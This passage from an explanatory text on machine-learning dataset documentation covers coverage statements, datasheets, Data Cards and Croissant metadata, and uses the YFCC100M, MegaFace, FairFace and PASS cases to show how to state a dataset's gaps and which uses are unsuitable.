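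Raising each of the 1,234 groups to 100 images would take at least 123,400 images. At $30 each, that is $3.7 million, and images of the rarest groups would cost more than average. A cheaper approach is to match the totals for each attribute separately, so that the dataset has the right share of women and the right share of older people, but this doesn't control the share of older women. The team therefore has to choose the few combinations that matter most for the intended use and report the rest as untested.

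### What a country quota can hide

Filling a quota for a continent or country tends to bring in the people who are easiest to reach. Africa supplied 44.7% of FHIBE's images, but countries that the World Bank classes as low-income supplied only 0.3%, about 30 images. The estimated low-income share for COCO, which was not designed to be diverse, is 0.4%. GeoDE's African photos come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and its other regions also rely on three or four countries each.

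In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem within India. They collected 100 male and 100 female faces for each of its 36 states and territories, 7,200 in all. Most came from Wikimedia Commons, where they could look up people's birthplaces, and they used image searches to find more for places such as Ladakh and Mizoram. When they used CLIP-style models to search the faces for an "Indian person", faces from a few states, including Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat, dominated the top 500 results. A dataset with the right number of Indian faces could be skewed towards the same states.

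Where a state had too few photos, the IndicFairFace team used flipped, rotated or recoloured copies, which add images but no new people. They later doubled the whole set to 14,400 images with colour changes. People with a photo on Wikimedia Commons are often politicians, actors or athletes, so a dataset balanced by state still doesn't show what ordinary people in each state look like, and may leave out farmers in both Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu.

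Teams should therefore base quotas on the differences that affect the model. For a stove detector, fuel type is probably more useful than country. Asking for a total of 500 photos of charcoal stoves from several countries might work better than asking for 500 photos of stoves from each country.

### People who may not want to be included

More accurate face recognition doesn't always benefit the people it recognises. Making fewer errors on a minority reduces false accusations against its members, but it also makes it easier for a hostile government to track them. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more images of marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility", the excessive scrutiny they already face.

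IBM released Diversity in Faces in 2019 to help researchers make face recognition fairer, but it hadn't asked the people in the photos for permission. Mohsin and colleagues list the dataset as a million images derived from YFCC100M. The photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences, and IndicFairFace also relies on openly licensed photos. A photographer's licence permits copying, but it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed to have it used to test a face-recognition system.

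Consent reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hutiri and Hoag list deepfakes and catfishing (posing as someone else online) among the risks for FHIBE's participants. They also note that a person's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some countries. Participants who withdraw can have their photos removed from later versions of the dataset, but not from software that other companies have already developed using those photos. Sony forbids using the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement, but relies on users to comply.

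However, staying out of a dataset is weak protection. The police may use the system on a minority whether or not its members were in the training data, and a less accurate system would produce more false matches. Exclusion also makes products that people do want, such as an app that checks moles for signs of cancer, work less well for them. The objection is therefore strongest against collecting faces for identification, much weaker against collecting photos of skin lesions from consenting patients, and weakest against collecting photos of household objects, which people can take without appearing in the picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked workers to avoid including people, and only 0.78% of GeoDE's images contained identifiable information.

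### When to narrow the scope instead

A dataset's stated scope should include a group only if the team can test a model on that group separately. A margin of error of about ±3 percentage points requires about 680 independent photos that are typical of the group and kept out of training. If the team has these photos, or can get them with the agreement of the people concerned, it should close the gap with the cheapest suitable method. Otherwise, it should narrow the scope and name the group as missing.

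By this rule, some gaps are cheap to repair. At GeoDE's price, 680 photos of stoves in Sierra Leone would cost about $730, though the team would first have to find people there to take them. The same number of photos of consenting people would cost about $20,000 at $30 each, before legal work and quality checks. A small research group might reasonably pay for the stove photos and leave faces out of its scope.

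Narrowing the scope is also the better choice if the model will never be used on the group, or if its members don't want to take part. But it doesn't help people who will have to use the model anyway. A company that plans to sell a stove detector in Freetown should collect photos from homes there before selling the detector there.

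## Stating the source, the dates and the known absences

A team that leaves a group out of a dataset's scope has to record the decision where later users will find it. Yahoo's ReadMe file for YFCC100M listed 25 fields for each item, from the upload date to the licence, and warned that some fields might be empty, but it contained no information on which places or people were scarce. Documentation templates, which give creators a fixed set of questions to answer, make such omissions less likely, but each template has its own gaps.

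### Datasheets and their questions about sampling

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) borrows an idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, even a simple capacitor, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small imperfection that is harmless in one circuit can cause another to fail. A datasheet for a dataset answers standard questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and uses.

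The team posted a first draft in March 2018 and revised it for about a year using comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners, civil servants and lawyers. They tried the questions on two existing datasets, including a well-known set of face photos, and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers moved each question to the stage of work it concerned. They also reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

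The questions on composition and collection that matter most for coverage are, in shortened form:

- If the items are a sample, what larger set do they come from?
- Is the sample representative of that set, for example geographically? How did the creators check this, or why is it not representative?
- What was the sampling strategy, and did items have known probabilities of selection?
- What information is missing from individual items, and why?
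- Which subpopulations, such as age groups, does the dataset identify, and how large is each?
- Over what period did the creators collect the data, and does it match the period when people made the items?
- Does the dataset rely on outside resources, such as web links, that may change?

The question about dates is useful because parts of a dataset can come from different periods, which a single date would hide. YFCC100M's items were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, but many members uploaded older pictures, including scans of books that they dated to the early 19th century. Yahoo later added place names from a map database as it stood in early 2016.

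The question about the larger set is weak because it covers only the sampling frame, the set that items come from, and Gebru and colleagues have no separate question about the target population. Yahoo's researchers could have answered it completely and honestly by describing their comparison with other public Flickr items, which covers only how well the dataset matches Flickr.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard fill this gap with three groups of questions that creators can add to a datasheet:

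- **Purpose:** Why did the creators collect the data, and what or who is the target population? If the data are for an AI system, what is its intended use?
- **Sampling method:** Did the creators aim for reflection, coverage or representatives? How exactly did they draw the sample, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it?
- **Evaluation:** Do the data represent the target population, or are they "good enough" for the purpose? What are the known limits, and what do measurements suited to the chosen concept show?

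The last group ties the evaluation to a purpose, so calling the data "representative" isn't a proper answer. But creators still decide what counts as good enough, and a team that decides after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever it has. It is better to write down a minimum beforehand, such as 680 test photos from each region.

### Data Cards and Croissant

Google's version of a datasheet is the Data Card, a structured summary that readers can scan quickly or read in detail. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe developing it over two years, making 22 cards with 12 teams at the company. Several of the template's 31 themes concern coverage, including attributes missing from the dataset or its documentation, the criteria for including and excluding items, known skews, and how people of different cultures, regions and economic backgrounds appear.

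Participants in the studies considered "known unknowns" as important as known facts. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a dataset's creator had withheld a number or never had it. In one example, a team had labelled the perceived age and gender of people in 30,000 Open Images photos, using 100,000 boxes drawn around them. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the company's reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. The discussion that followed traced the high percentage to how small many people appeared in the photos, since 30% of the boxes filled less than 1% of the image. The team then added a section on box sizes to the dataset's card.

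Pushkarna and colleagues found that other creators often copied a finished card for a similar dataset, errors included, and deleted questions that seemed irrelevant. These creators also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. A reader who sees "N/A" next to "representation of people" can't tell whether the dataset contains no people or its creators didn't check.

Both kinds of document are mostly prose, which software can't easily search or compare. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a format that describes a dataset in a file with fixed, named fields, so search engines can find the dataset and programs can load it. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the format, reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant files.

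A dataset can have a Croissant file and still lack a coverage statement. The fields required by MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) include a name, description, creator, licence and publication date, but none for the target population or missing groups. The specification's running example is PASS, a dataset without humans, whose photos come from YFCC100M. PASS came out in 2021, but none of its photos were uploaded to Flickr after 2014. Anyone who relied on the publication date would think the photos were at least seven years newer than they are. Creators can add the date of each photo, as the example does, but don't have to.

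*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) extended Croissant with fields drawn from datasheets, Data Cards and similar templates. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) lists 20 of these fields, including missing data, collection period, biases and limitations. Nineteen take free text, so a program can find the "biases" field but can't easily tell whether it holds a count for every country or an empty phrase. When practitioners tried the format on ten datasets, they agreed less about the responsible-AI fields than about the core ones. The specification mentions a field for the demographics of the people the data describe, but leaves it out of the list of properties and postpones most work on inclusion to later versions.

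In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that everyone who submits a dataset to the track must now fill in a minimum set of metadata fields. NeurIPS expects them to name the dataset's gaps and underrepresented populations, and to give its collection period and geographic scope.

| Template | What creators have to think about | What they can still leave out |
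|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Larger set, sampling strategy, dates, missing information | Target population |
| Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's questions | Target population, type of representativeness, measured fit | Dates, changes after release |
| Data Card | Missing attributes, exclusion criteria, known skews | What "N/A" means |
| Croissant, core fields | Files, licence, publication date | Everything about who or what is missing |
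| Croissant, responsible-AI fields | Biases, limitations, collection period | Numbers, denominators and baselines |

A datasheet that also answers Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's questions covers most of what a reader needs, and creators can link to it from a Croissant file. The newest version of Croissant also lets creators link a dataset to its sources in a form that software can follow. A user of PASS could then find a coverage statement for YFCC100M, though PASS's makers would have to add a description of what they removed.

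### What a coverage statement should contain

A coverage statement is the part of the scope statement that describes who and what the dataset includes. It can be short if it has the following nine items.

| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Target population | The people, places or images that the dataset should support conclusions about |
| Sampling frame | Where the items could come from, and under which licences |
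| Selection steps | Every search, filter and preference, with the number of items left after each |
| Dates | When people made the items, when they uploaded them, and when the team collected and released them |
| Counts | The number of items in each group, with a denominator and a baseline |
| Groups absent | Those that a rule excluded, and those the team looked for and didn't find |
| Groups present only as others saw them | Places photographed mostly by visitors, and people whose attributes a stranger guessed |
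| Attributes never measured | What nobody counted, and why |
| Changes since release | Items removed, corrected or added, with the date or version number |

Creators should record the selection steps while they work. A team that applied five filters and kept only the final images may never be able to work out how many photos from each country the third filter removed.

A percentage can mislead readers when its denominator isn't stated. Yahoo's researchers reported that 46.2% of YFCC100M's videos came from the United States. Only 103,506 of the 793,436 videos (13%) have a geotag, so the figure is almost certainly a share of those. If so, the videos known to be American make up only about 6% of the total. The true share could be anywhere from 6% to 93%, depending on how many of the videos without a geotag are also American.

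Percentages for content also depend on the denominator. Flickr reported that automatic detectors had found 12.5 million indoor items and 33.0 million outdoor ones. Indoor scenes are 12.5% of the full 100 million items, or 27.5% of those that got either label (assuming few got both). The second figure is safer, because Flickr said it ran the detectors on "a large sample" but didn't give its size. Neither figure measures the share of photos that show homes, since concert halls and restaurants are also indoors.

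*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of five collections of images and text, is a good model for stating denominators and baselines. It defines a country's share of a collection as its part of the items that the researchers could assign to a country. The baseline is the country's part of the combined GDP of the countries kept in the analysis for that collection. A reader who thinks population is the better baseline can replace the GDP figures and recalculate.

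Groups photographed only by outsiders need a separate entry because photo counts can make them look well covered. Flickr has thousands of photos geotagged in Sierra Leone, but non-locals took most of them. Labels can also reflect only an outsider's view. If annotators guessed the gender of everyone in a dataset, the statement should call the result "perceived gender" and describe the annotators.

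### Measured and absent, measured and scarce, or not measured

Suppose a team wants to report on charcoal stoves in a dataset of kitchen photos. The team's statement could contain any of these sentences, depending on what it did.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured and absent | "We checked 3,000 random photos and found no charcoal stoves. Their share is probably below 0.1%." |
| Measured and scarce | "We found 12 charcoal stoves in 3,000 random photos (0.4%). In the target population, 30% of households cook on charcoal." |
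| Not measured | "We did not record what fuel each stove uses." |

The 0.1% limit in the top row comes from a simple calculation. If charcoal stoves make up a share p of the photos, the chance that n random photos include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 3,000 kitchen photos includes no charcoal stoves, the 95% upper confidence limit on their share of the dataset is about 0.1%. In a dataset of 100 million photos, that would still allow up to 100,000 photos of them. "Absent" therefore means absent from the sample, unless a rule excluded the group. For example, we know without sampling that YFCC100M has no photos uploaded after Yahoo compiled it.

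A statement should give both the ratio and the count for a scarce group. India's representation ratio in Open Images was about 0.11, but the dataset still had roughly 40,000 photos known to be from India. That is far too few for a dataset that should reflect the world's population, but it could be plenty for testing a model on Indian street scenes.

Dataset creators can easily mistake missing labels for missing photos. Few of the Flickr images that Naggita and colleagues found for Rwanda had a geotag, so counting geotags makes photos of the country look scarcer than they are. Most of those images belong under "not measured", because nobody had recorded exactly where they came from.

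A list of the scarcest groups can also omit groups that are missing entirely. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* ranks the ten countries with the lowest shares in each collection, but only among countries with at least two items. This avoids a long list of countries that appear once by chance, but it also excludes countries with no items, so a coverage statement should name those separately.

### A coverage statement for YFCC100M

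The statement below uses counts from Flickr and Yahoo's researchers. It also uses later findings on contributors (Kalkowski and colleagues), countries and visitors (*REVISE*), and the archive (DSIAC).

> This statement takes public Flickr uploads from 2004 to 2014 as the target population. YFCC100M lists 99,206,564 photos and 793,436 videos by about 580,000 members. For the countries, cameras, dates and visual concepts compared, its shares are within 3.5 percentage points of the target population's. The sampling frame was public items under Creative Commons licences, 31.8% of which allow commercial use. Yahoo left out items marked "screenshot" or "other", included as many videos and geotagged photos as possible (about half of the dataset), and drew the rest at random. Many photos are older than their upload dates. The selection rules excluded private photos, photos with all rights reserved,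 and anything uploaded after Yahoo compiled the list in 2014. Photos from Africa are scarce relative to its population. The United States had 4.4% of the world's people but 46.2% of the videos with a known location. Half of all items come from 1.7% of contributors. Judging by photographers' tags, visitors took most of the photos in about 47% of 196 countries. The following were not measured: the countries of the 51.5% of items without a geotag; the income, religion and disabilities of the people shown; and whether they agreed to appear. In 2019, an archive held 99,171,688 image files, some of which may no longer be public on Flickr. The dataset may also lack groups that this statement doesn't mention. This statement was last revised in December 2026.

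The 31.8% licence figure is a share of YFCC100M's items, and the share among all Creative Commons photos on Flickr may differ.

How representative the dataset looks depends on the target population. If the target were all the world's photographs, the dataset's good match with Flickr would matter little, and the main limitation would be the lack of any comparison with photographs from elsewhere.

### What a user can decide from it

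NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for filling in the required fields, asks authors for the actual distribution, for example that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It warns against sentences like "This dataset may contain biases", which many creators would otherwise write. That sentence is true of every dataset, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them or decide what to check.

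With the longer statement, a company can see that it may use at most about 31.8 million of the items in a product. A team that needs pictures of shared electric scooters, which became common after 2014, can look elsewhere without downloading anything. A researcher who wants to compare countries learns that more than half of the items have no location, and can budget for finding out where a random sample of them were taken. Someone studying how wheelchair users appear in photos learns that no count exists and they will have to make one.

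A user can tell from the statement which groups to test on first, starting with people in African countries and in places photographed mostly by visitors. The statement doesn't predict how well a model trained on YFCC100M will work in any particular place.

### When creators lack demographic data

Most creators of photo datasets don't know the age, income or ethnicity of the people in their pictures. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to find biases, and that creators who take data from websites usually have no way to ask. They suggest using figures for the whole group where they exist. For instance, a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron doesn't give each employee's demographic details, but figures for the whole workforce are available.

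A survey of Flickr's members would describe the photographers, not the people they photographed. It may not describe a Flickr dataset's photographers well either, because members who choose open licences may differ from the rest and a few very active members supply a large part of the photos. The survey would belong in the statement, with its date, as background on Flickr, and the people in the photos would still be recorded as "not measured".

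Creators could also label a small random sample, but labelling people's personal attributes raises privacy problems. Yahoo's terms forbid any analysis that could reveal personally identifiable information beyond what the dataset already contains. Counting stoves is harmless, but matching contributors to their home addresses to estimate their incomes would clearly break this rule. Even a table of totals can expose someone if the photos are public, because a reader who sees that it lists one teenage wheelchair user in Tuvalu can search the photos for that person.

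Creators can reduce these risks by publishing only totals and merging very small groups, although merging removes detail about the groups that are easiest to overlook. They can also delete the labels for individual people after counting them, but then nobody can check the count. Where possible, creators should ask people directly and with consent, as Sony did for FHIBE.

Leaving personal attributes unmeasured is usually reasonable for a dataset of household objects, if the creators explain why. They can still record the type of home, the fuel or the country, which probably matter more for recognising a stove. The case for leaving personal attributes unmeasured is much weaker for a dataset that will be used to build face recognition. If the creators can't find out whether it covers dark-skinned women, they shouldn't present it as suitable for a product that will be used on them.

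Documentation also takes time and may expose a company to legal claims or reveal trade secrets. The time is fairly modest compared with what it takes to build a dataset. One team at Google spent about 20 hours on the Data Card for a collection of biographies, although the questions led them to rethink parts of the dataset, which took longer. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the work felt much heavier when teams left it until the end.

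### Why a list of absences is never complete

No creator can list everyone and everything that a dataset lacks. People differ in too many ways, and creators may not know that some groups or objects exist. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that guaranteeing representativeness is practically impossible. Readers may also take a long list of absences as complete and assume that the dataset covers everything else.

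The warning at the end of the YFCC100M statement deals with part of this problem by making "not measured" the default. The description of the frame and the selection steps helps more because it lets readers work out absences that the creators never considered. From that description, but not from a list of underrepresented countries, someone designing a hospital robot could infer that YFCC100M has few ordinary photos of wards, since hospitals often restrict photography and patients rarely publish such pictures.

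The statement should also change as people learn more. Gebru and colleagues ask creators whether they will correct errors and how others can contribute. In Croissant, creators can record a version number and a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) so users can tell whether they have the files the statement describes.

Some absences will become clear only when people use the finished system. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend monitoring it continuously and, where mistakes would be dangerous, starting in "shadow mode", in which the system makes predictions but nobody acts on them. A stove detector could run this way in Freetown for a month while its developers compared its predictions with residents' reports.

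Dataset creators often don't hear about such failures. The Open Images team that released the age and gender labels had no contact with the people who used its dataset, and learned only later that some had found the card useful. A coverage statement should include an address for reporting missing groups and the name of someone responsible for adding them.

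## Stating which uses are suitable and which are not

Readers of a coverage statement learn what is missing, but they still have to work out what that means for their own project. Datasheets therefore include a section on uses, which Gebru and colleagues added after trying out an early draft. In shortened form, its questions are:

- Has anyone used the dataset already, and for what?
- Does a public list link to the papers or systems that use it?
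- What other tasks could it serve?
- Could anything about its contents, collection or labelling lead to harm, such as stereotyping, poor service or legal risk? What could a user do about it?
- Are there tasks for which nobody should use it?

The last two questions produce the restrictions, and they are easy to answer too vaguely. Gebru and colleagues' example is a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of 13,233 news photos for testing whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. The datasheet reports that 77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are white and only 1.57% are aged 20 or under. But its answers about uses don't mention these figures. They describe the risk of harm as minimal because the photos were already public, and advise against high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

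A school that wants face recognition at its gate may not think of this as high-stakes. It would not learn from the answers about uses that a good score on this dataset is almost no evidence of how well a system works on children's faces. The point about public photos covers only the harm of exposing something private. People can also be harmed later by what a face-recognition system does.

### From a documented gap to a restriction

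A gap restricts a use only if the finished system will encounter what is missing and the task depends on it. For each use where both are true, creators should name the use, the gap that matters, the likely failure, who bears it, and what test or added data would lift the restriction. An invented example for a set of street photos follows this pattern:

> This dataset alone is not suitable for training pedestrian detectors for delivery robots. Nobody has counted the wheelchair users in it, so a detector may fail to recognise them, and a robot that doesn't stop could harm them. This restriction does not apply to any detector that finds every wheelchair user in 600 independent photos, taken with consent and from the height of the robot's camera.

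The number 600 comes from the 3/n rule. If the detector misses nobody in 600 photos, its true miss rate is probably below 0.5%. A team that needs to show a lower rate has to take more photos.

Naming the people harmed when the detector fails shows whose photos the test should include. It also matters because the people who buy the robots, and could demand a better detector, are mostly not the people at risk. Stating the condition for lifting the restriction lets users work to meet it instead of ignoring the warning or abandoning the dataset.

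Creators should describe suitable uses just as precisely, because a list of forbidden uses, like a list of absences, is never complete.

### Three reasons for calling a use unsuitable

A use can be unsuitable because the data can't support it, because a licence or the dataset's terms forbid it, or because it could harm the people shown. Each example below is unsuitable for only one of these reasons.

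| Reason | Example | What would remove the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The data can't support it | Estimating how many of the world's households cook on charcoal from freely licensed photos of empty kitchens | Better data on households |
| The licence or terms forbid it | Printing photos licensed for non-commercial use in a plant guide that is for sale | The photographers' permission, or other photos |
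| The people shown could be harmed | Building a tool to identify strangers from wedding photos that anyone may reuse with credit | The people's consent, or leaving them out |

A use statement should explain why a use is suitable or unsuitable, because fixing one problem may leave others unchanged or make them worse. For instance, adding photos of a persecuted minority would fill a gap in the data but increase the risk of its members being tracked.

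A Creative Commons licence deals only with the second reason, and only in part. It gives the photographer's permission to copy one picture. The photographer chose the licence without knowing which other pictures would be in the dataset, so it doesn't show whether the dataset covers the right people and places.

The photographer is also usually not the person in the picture. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, analysed MegaFace, a set of face photos from YFCC100M that shows 672,057 people and draws on 48,383 Flickr accounts. Even if every account owner appears in their own photos, only about 7% of those people could have chosen a licence. The share may be somewhat higher, because MegaFace counts a person separately in each account where they appear.

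Changing the licence later doesn't undo the permission. *PASS* notes that a photographer who chose the licence that requires only credit can't revoke it for users who keep to its conditions. A parent who regrets sharing a child's picture can take it off Flickr, but people who already have a copy may keep using it.

Dataset builders often ignore even the conditions of the licence. Harvey found 57,245 COCO photos of people under Creative Commons licences, more than 99% of which required credit, and COCO credited none of the photographers. He also argues that giving the required credit in a face dataset may break privacy law, because it publishes a real name next to measurements of a face. This argument is most convincing for self-portraits. In other photos, the name usually belongs to someone other than the person pictured, though it could still help to identify a relative of the photographer.

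### MegaFace, Diversity in Faces and FairFace

Researchers at the University of Washington created MegaFace to test and improve face recognition on very large numbers of people. They ran a face detector on photos from YFCC100M and published 4.75 million faces from 3.3 million photos. The university required users to agree to use the dataset only for non-commercial research and education, and anyone who worked for a company had to accept the terms on the company's behalf.

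The camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies Megvii and SenseTime were among those that asked for the data, according to a list that the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill obtained through a public-records request. Harvey also links MegaFace to Europol and the Turkish police. He found that 69% of its photos carried licences that prohibit commercial use, and concludes that companies profited from them anyway. The list alone doesn't prove that any particular company broke the terms, since company researchers can do non-commercial work. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in 2019, within days of a critical *New York Times* article, but didn't announce the dataset's retirement until around June 2020.

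MegaFace's terms limited who could profit from the dataset but not what kind of face recognition it could help build, so research for a police force or a surveillance company could comply with them. A use statement could have ruled out systems that identify people without their knowledge and given the university a reason to refuse some requests.

IBM intended its Diversity in Faces dataset to make face recognition fairer. The dataset gave measurements and labels, including facial proportions, skin colour, age and gender, for about a million faces from YFCC100M. Harvey found that the photos' ten most common tags included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends". IBM withdrew the dataset in 2019 after NBC News reported on where the photos came from.

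People from Illinois then sued IBM and four other companies under the state's law on biometric data, which covers measurements that can identify someone. Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports that in 2020 a judge let most of the claims against IBM proceed and rejected its argument that the law exempts photographs. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and the face-recognition company FaceFirst ended by agreement, and that Amazon and Microsoft won because too little of what they did took place in Illinois. The courts also found that neither Amazon nor Microsoft had used the dataset to improve its face recognition.

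Google won a dismissal in March 2024, but the plaintiffs changed their complaint and a court later dismissed only part of it, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) dates the settlement notice to October 10, 2025, and the terms are not public. None of these outcomes resolved whether IBM had needed consent from the people in the photos.

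The other companies could have learned from a use statement, before downloading anything, that nobody in the photos had agreed to the measurements. The experience of Amazon and Microsoft supports the advice in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) to check a dataset's terms before downloading it, because downloading alone can create legal liability. A statement written at release would have come too late for IBM, since the complaint was about making the measurements at all. Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read all the datasheet's questions before collecting any data. If IBM had done this in 2018, it might have asked people for consent or measured fewer things.

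FairFace, also from 2019, contains 108,501 face photos, mostly from YFCC100M, labelled by age, gender and seven racial groups. Its makers balanced the racial groups so that researchers could train and compare models more fairly. Harvey classes it as a face-recognition dataset, but its labels don't include identities, so they are better suited to training software that guesses a stranger's race, age or gender.

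Later, programmers could load FairFace from the AI platform Hugging Face without seeing any licence. A separate page there offered face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software can use to compare faces. Hugging Face removed both within hours of a complaint. As of 2022, FairFace was still available from its makers' page.

FairFace covers its seven racial groups well but doesn't reflect any real population. Its makers could have recommended it for comparing a model's error rates between groups, and advised against using it to estimate how common each group is or to sort real people by race. This statement would have helped only if it had appeared wherever people could load the data, because programmers who used Hugging Face's shortcut would not have seen a warning on the makers' page.

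### PASS, a dataset without people

PASS prevents some uses more reliably, by leaving out the images they need. It was meant to replace ImageNet in pretraining while avoiding three of its problems: unclear licences, images of people who had never agreed to take part, and the biases that come from search engines and category labels.

The team started with the 17 million YFCC100M photos whose licences require only credit. Removing damaged and single-colour files left 10 million, and software that detects faces and bodies cut this to 6 million. The team then took at most 80 photos from each photographer, which left about 1.4 million for paid annotators to check. The annotators removed another 2%, mostly because of car number plates.

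The team checked two samples of 1,000 images and found two minor cases that the annotators had missed. At that rate, about 1,400 images in the whole dataset would contain a person or some personal information. That is far too few to train a face-recognition system, but enough that the documentation should say "almost no people" rather than "none".

In 2021, the makers pretrained the same kind of model on PASS and on ImageNet, then adapted both to other tasks.

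| Task | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in COCO (average precision) | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Estimating the poses of people (average precision) | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| Naming types of scene (accuracy) | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| Naming objects in small pictures (accuracy) | 91.6% | 81.0% |

PASS did clearly worse only on the last of these tasks. Its makers say this is because ImageNet includes all the categories in that test. The models tested were much smaller than those of 2026, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

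The datasheet for PASS also restricts the dataset to research and forbids linking photos to usernames, which are there only for credit. The paper adds that researchers cannot learn models of people from PASS alone and, because it has no labels, cannot use it alone as a benchmark. The photos' own licence permits commercial use, so a company could probably avoid the research restriction by taking the same photos from YFCC100M.

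PASS has the same geographic limits as its source, YFCC100M. About 552,000 of its photos have a location, and most of these are in the United States, Europe and Japan. The makers suspect that tourists took many of the photos from poorer countries, and warn that treating the dataset as free of bias might lead to false claims of fairness. Removing photos of people probably removed many objects that people hold, wear or use. PASS may therefore show fewer cooking pots in use than YFCC100M, even though cooking pots raise no privacy concern.

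### Six uses of YFCC100M

The table applies the pattern to YFCC100M. The verdicts are for the dataset on its own.

| Use | Verdict | Gap that matters | Likely failure and who bears it | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how Flickr members tagged openly licensed photos from 2004 to 2014 | Suitable | Photos that are private or have all rights reserved | Wrong conclusions about Flickr as a whole, for readers of the study | A comparison with photos under other licences |
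| Recognising famous landmarks | Suitable for sights popular before 2014 | Newer buildings and places with few visitors | Wrong names for local monuments, for people who live nearby | Photos of the missing places |
| General pretraining | Suitable with conditions | Few photos of home life or from poorer countries | Lower accuracy for users there | Separate tests for each group of users, and a licence check for commercial products |
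| Recognising household objects in low-income homes | Unsuitable | Few ordinary interiors, and many photos by visitors | Soap labelled as food, for the families who use the product | Training photos from such homes, and about 680 independent test photos for each group |
| Estimating how common something is in the world | Unsuitable | Unknown chances of inclusion | A wrong figure that looks precise, for people affected by decisions based on it | An outside sample that measures the same thing |
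| Face recognition | Unsuitable | No consent from the people shown, and no count of their ages or skin tones | False matches and unwanted tracking, for the people shown and those the system scans | A new dataset with consent and separate tests, for a use that doesn't harm the people it identifies |

One exception to the first verdict is that the dataset is unsuitable for estimating how often Flickr members add geotags, because Yahoo's researchers favoured geotagged photos when selecting it. Users can avoid this kind of mistake by checking whether the feature they want to count affected which photos were selected.

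The same gap in a dataset can rule out one use and hardly matter for another. Visitors took many of the photos from poorer countries, which is a serious problem for recognising stoves but does little harm for recognising the landmarks that visitors come to see.

The conditions for pretraining depend on the product. A team that doesn't need photos of people can filter them out, as the makers of PASS did. Companies also have to decide what to do about the 68.2% of items whose licences don't allow commercial use. It is unclear whether such a licence also covers a model trained on the photo. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) quotes a representative of the software library PyTorch, who called a similar question about ImageNet "a subjective matter of comfort".

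A short calculation shows why the dataset can't support estimates about the world. Suppose 2% of its kitchen photos show charcoal stoves, and other kitchens are k times as likely to enter the dataset as kitchens with charcoal stoves. The true share of charcoal kitchens is then

share = 0.02k / (0.02k + 0.98)

The share is 2% if k is 1, 17% if k is 10, and 45% if k is 40. The dataset doesn't show which value of k is right. Someone could work out k from an outside survey, but that survey would already have given them the share.

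Face recognition is unsuitable for all three reasons: nobody has measured the mix of faces, the people shown never agreed to it, and the dataset's terms appear to forbid it. In the ReadMe file, Thomee and colleagues require users to sign an agreement and ban them from inferring further personal information, so matching a face to a name would break the terms. Yet Harvey lists at least five face datasets that other teams took directly from YFCC100M.

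### What creators can do when warnings aren't enough

Those five datasets illustrate two objections to statements about suitable and unsuitable uses. Creators can't foresee every use, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, and users can ignore what creators write.

Peng and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M (photos of public figures) and DukeMTMC (video of people on a university campus). They found 41 derivatives (altered versions of the datasets or models trained on them). They judged that 21 of these made possible a new application that raised ethical concerns. For example, one team added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that others could work on recognising people who cover their faces.

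Dataset creators can't predict every misuse, but they can partly deal with this by listing the uses they have checked and requiring a separate test for anything else. This rule will delay some harmless and valuable uses, so it makes more sense for photos of faces than for photos of stoves.

The second objection is harder to answer, because a warning influences only people willing to follow it. Creators can back up a warning in four ways.

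**Gated access.** Creators can make people apply for the data and explain what they want it for. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) raises the question of whether stating the proper uses is enough or creators must restrict access. MegaFace shows that an application form does little if hardly anyone gets turned down, though Hill could find out which companies had asked for the data only because the form left a record. Creators also can't control copies of the data by restricting access to the original. After Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, people could still download it from a file-sharing site.

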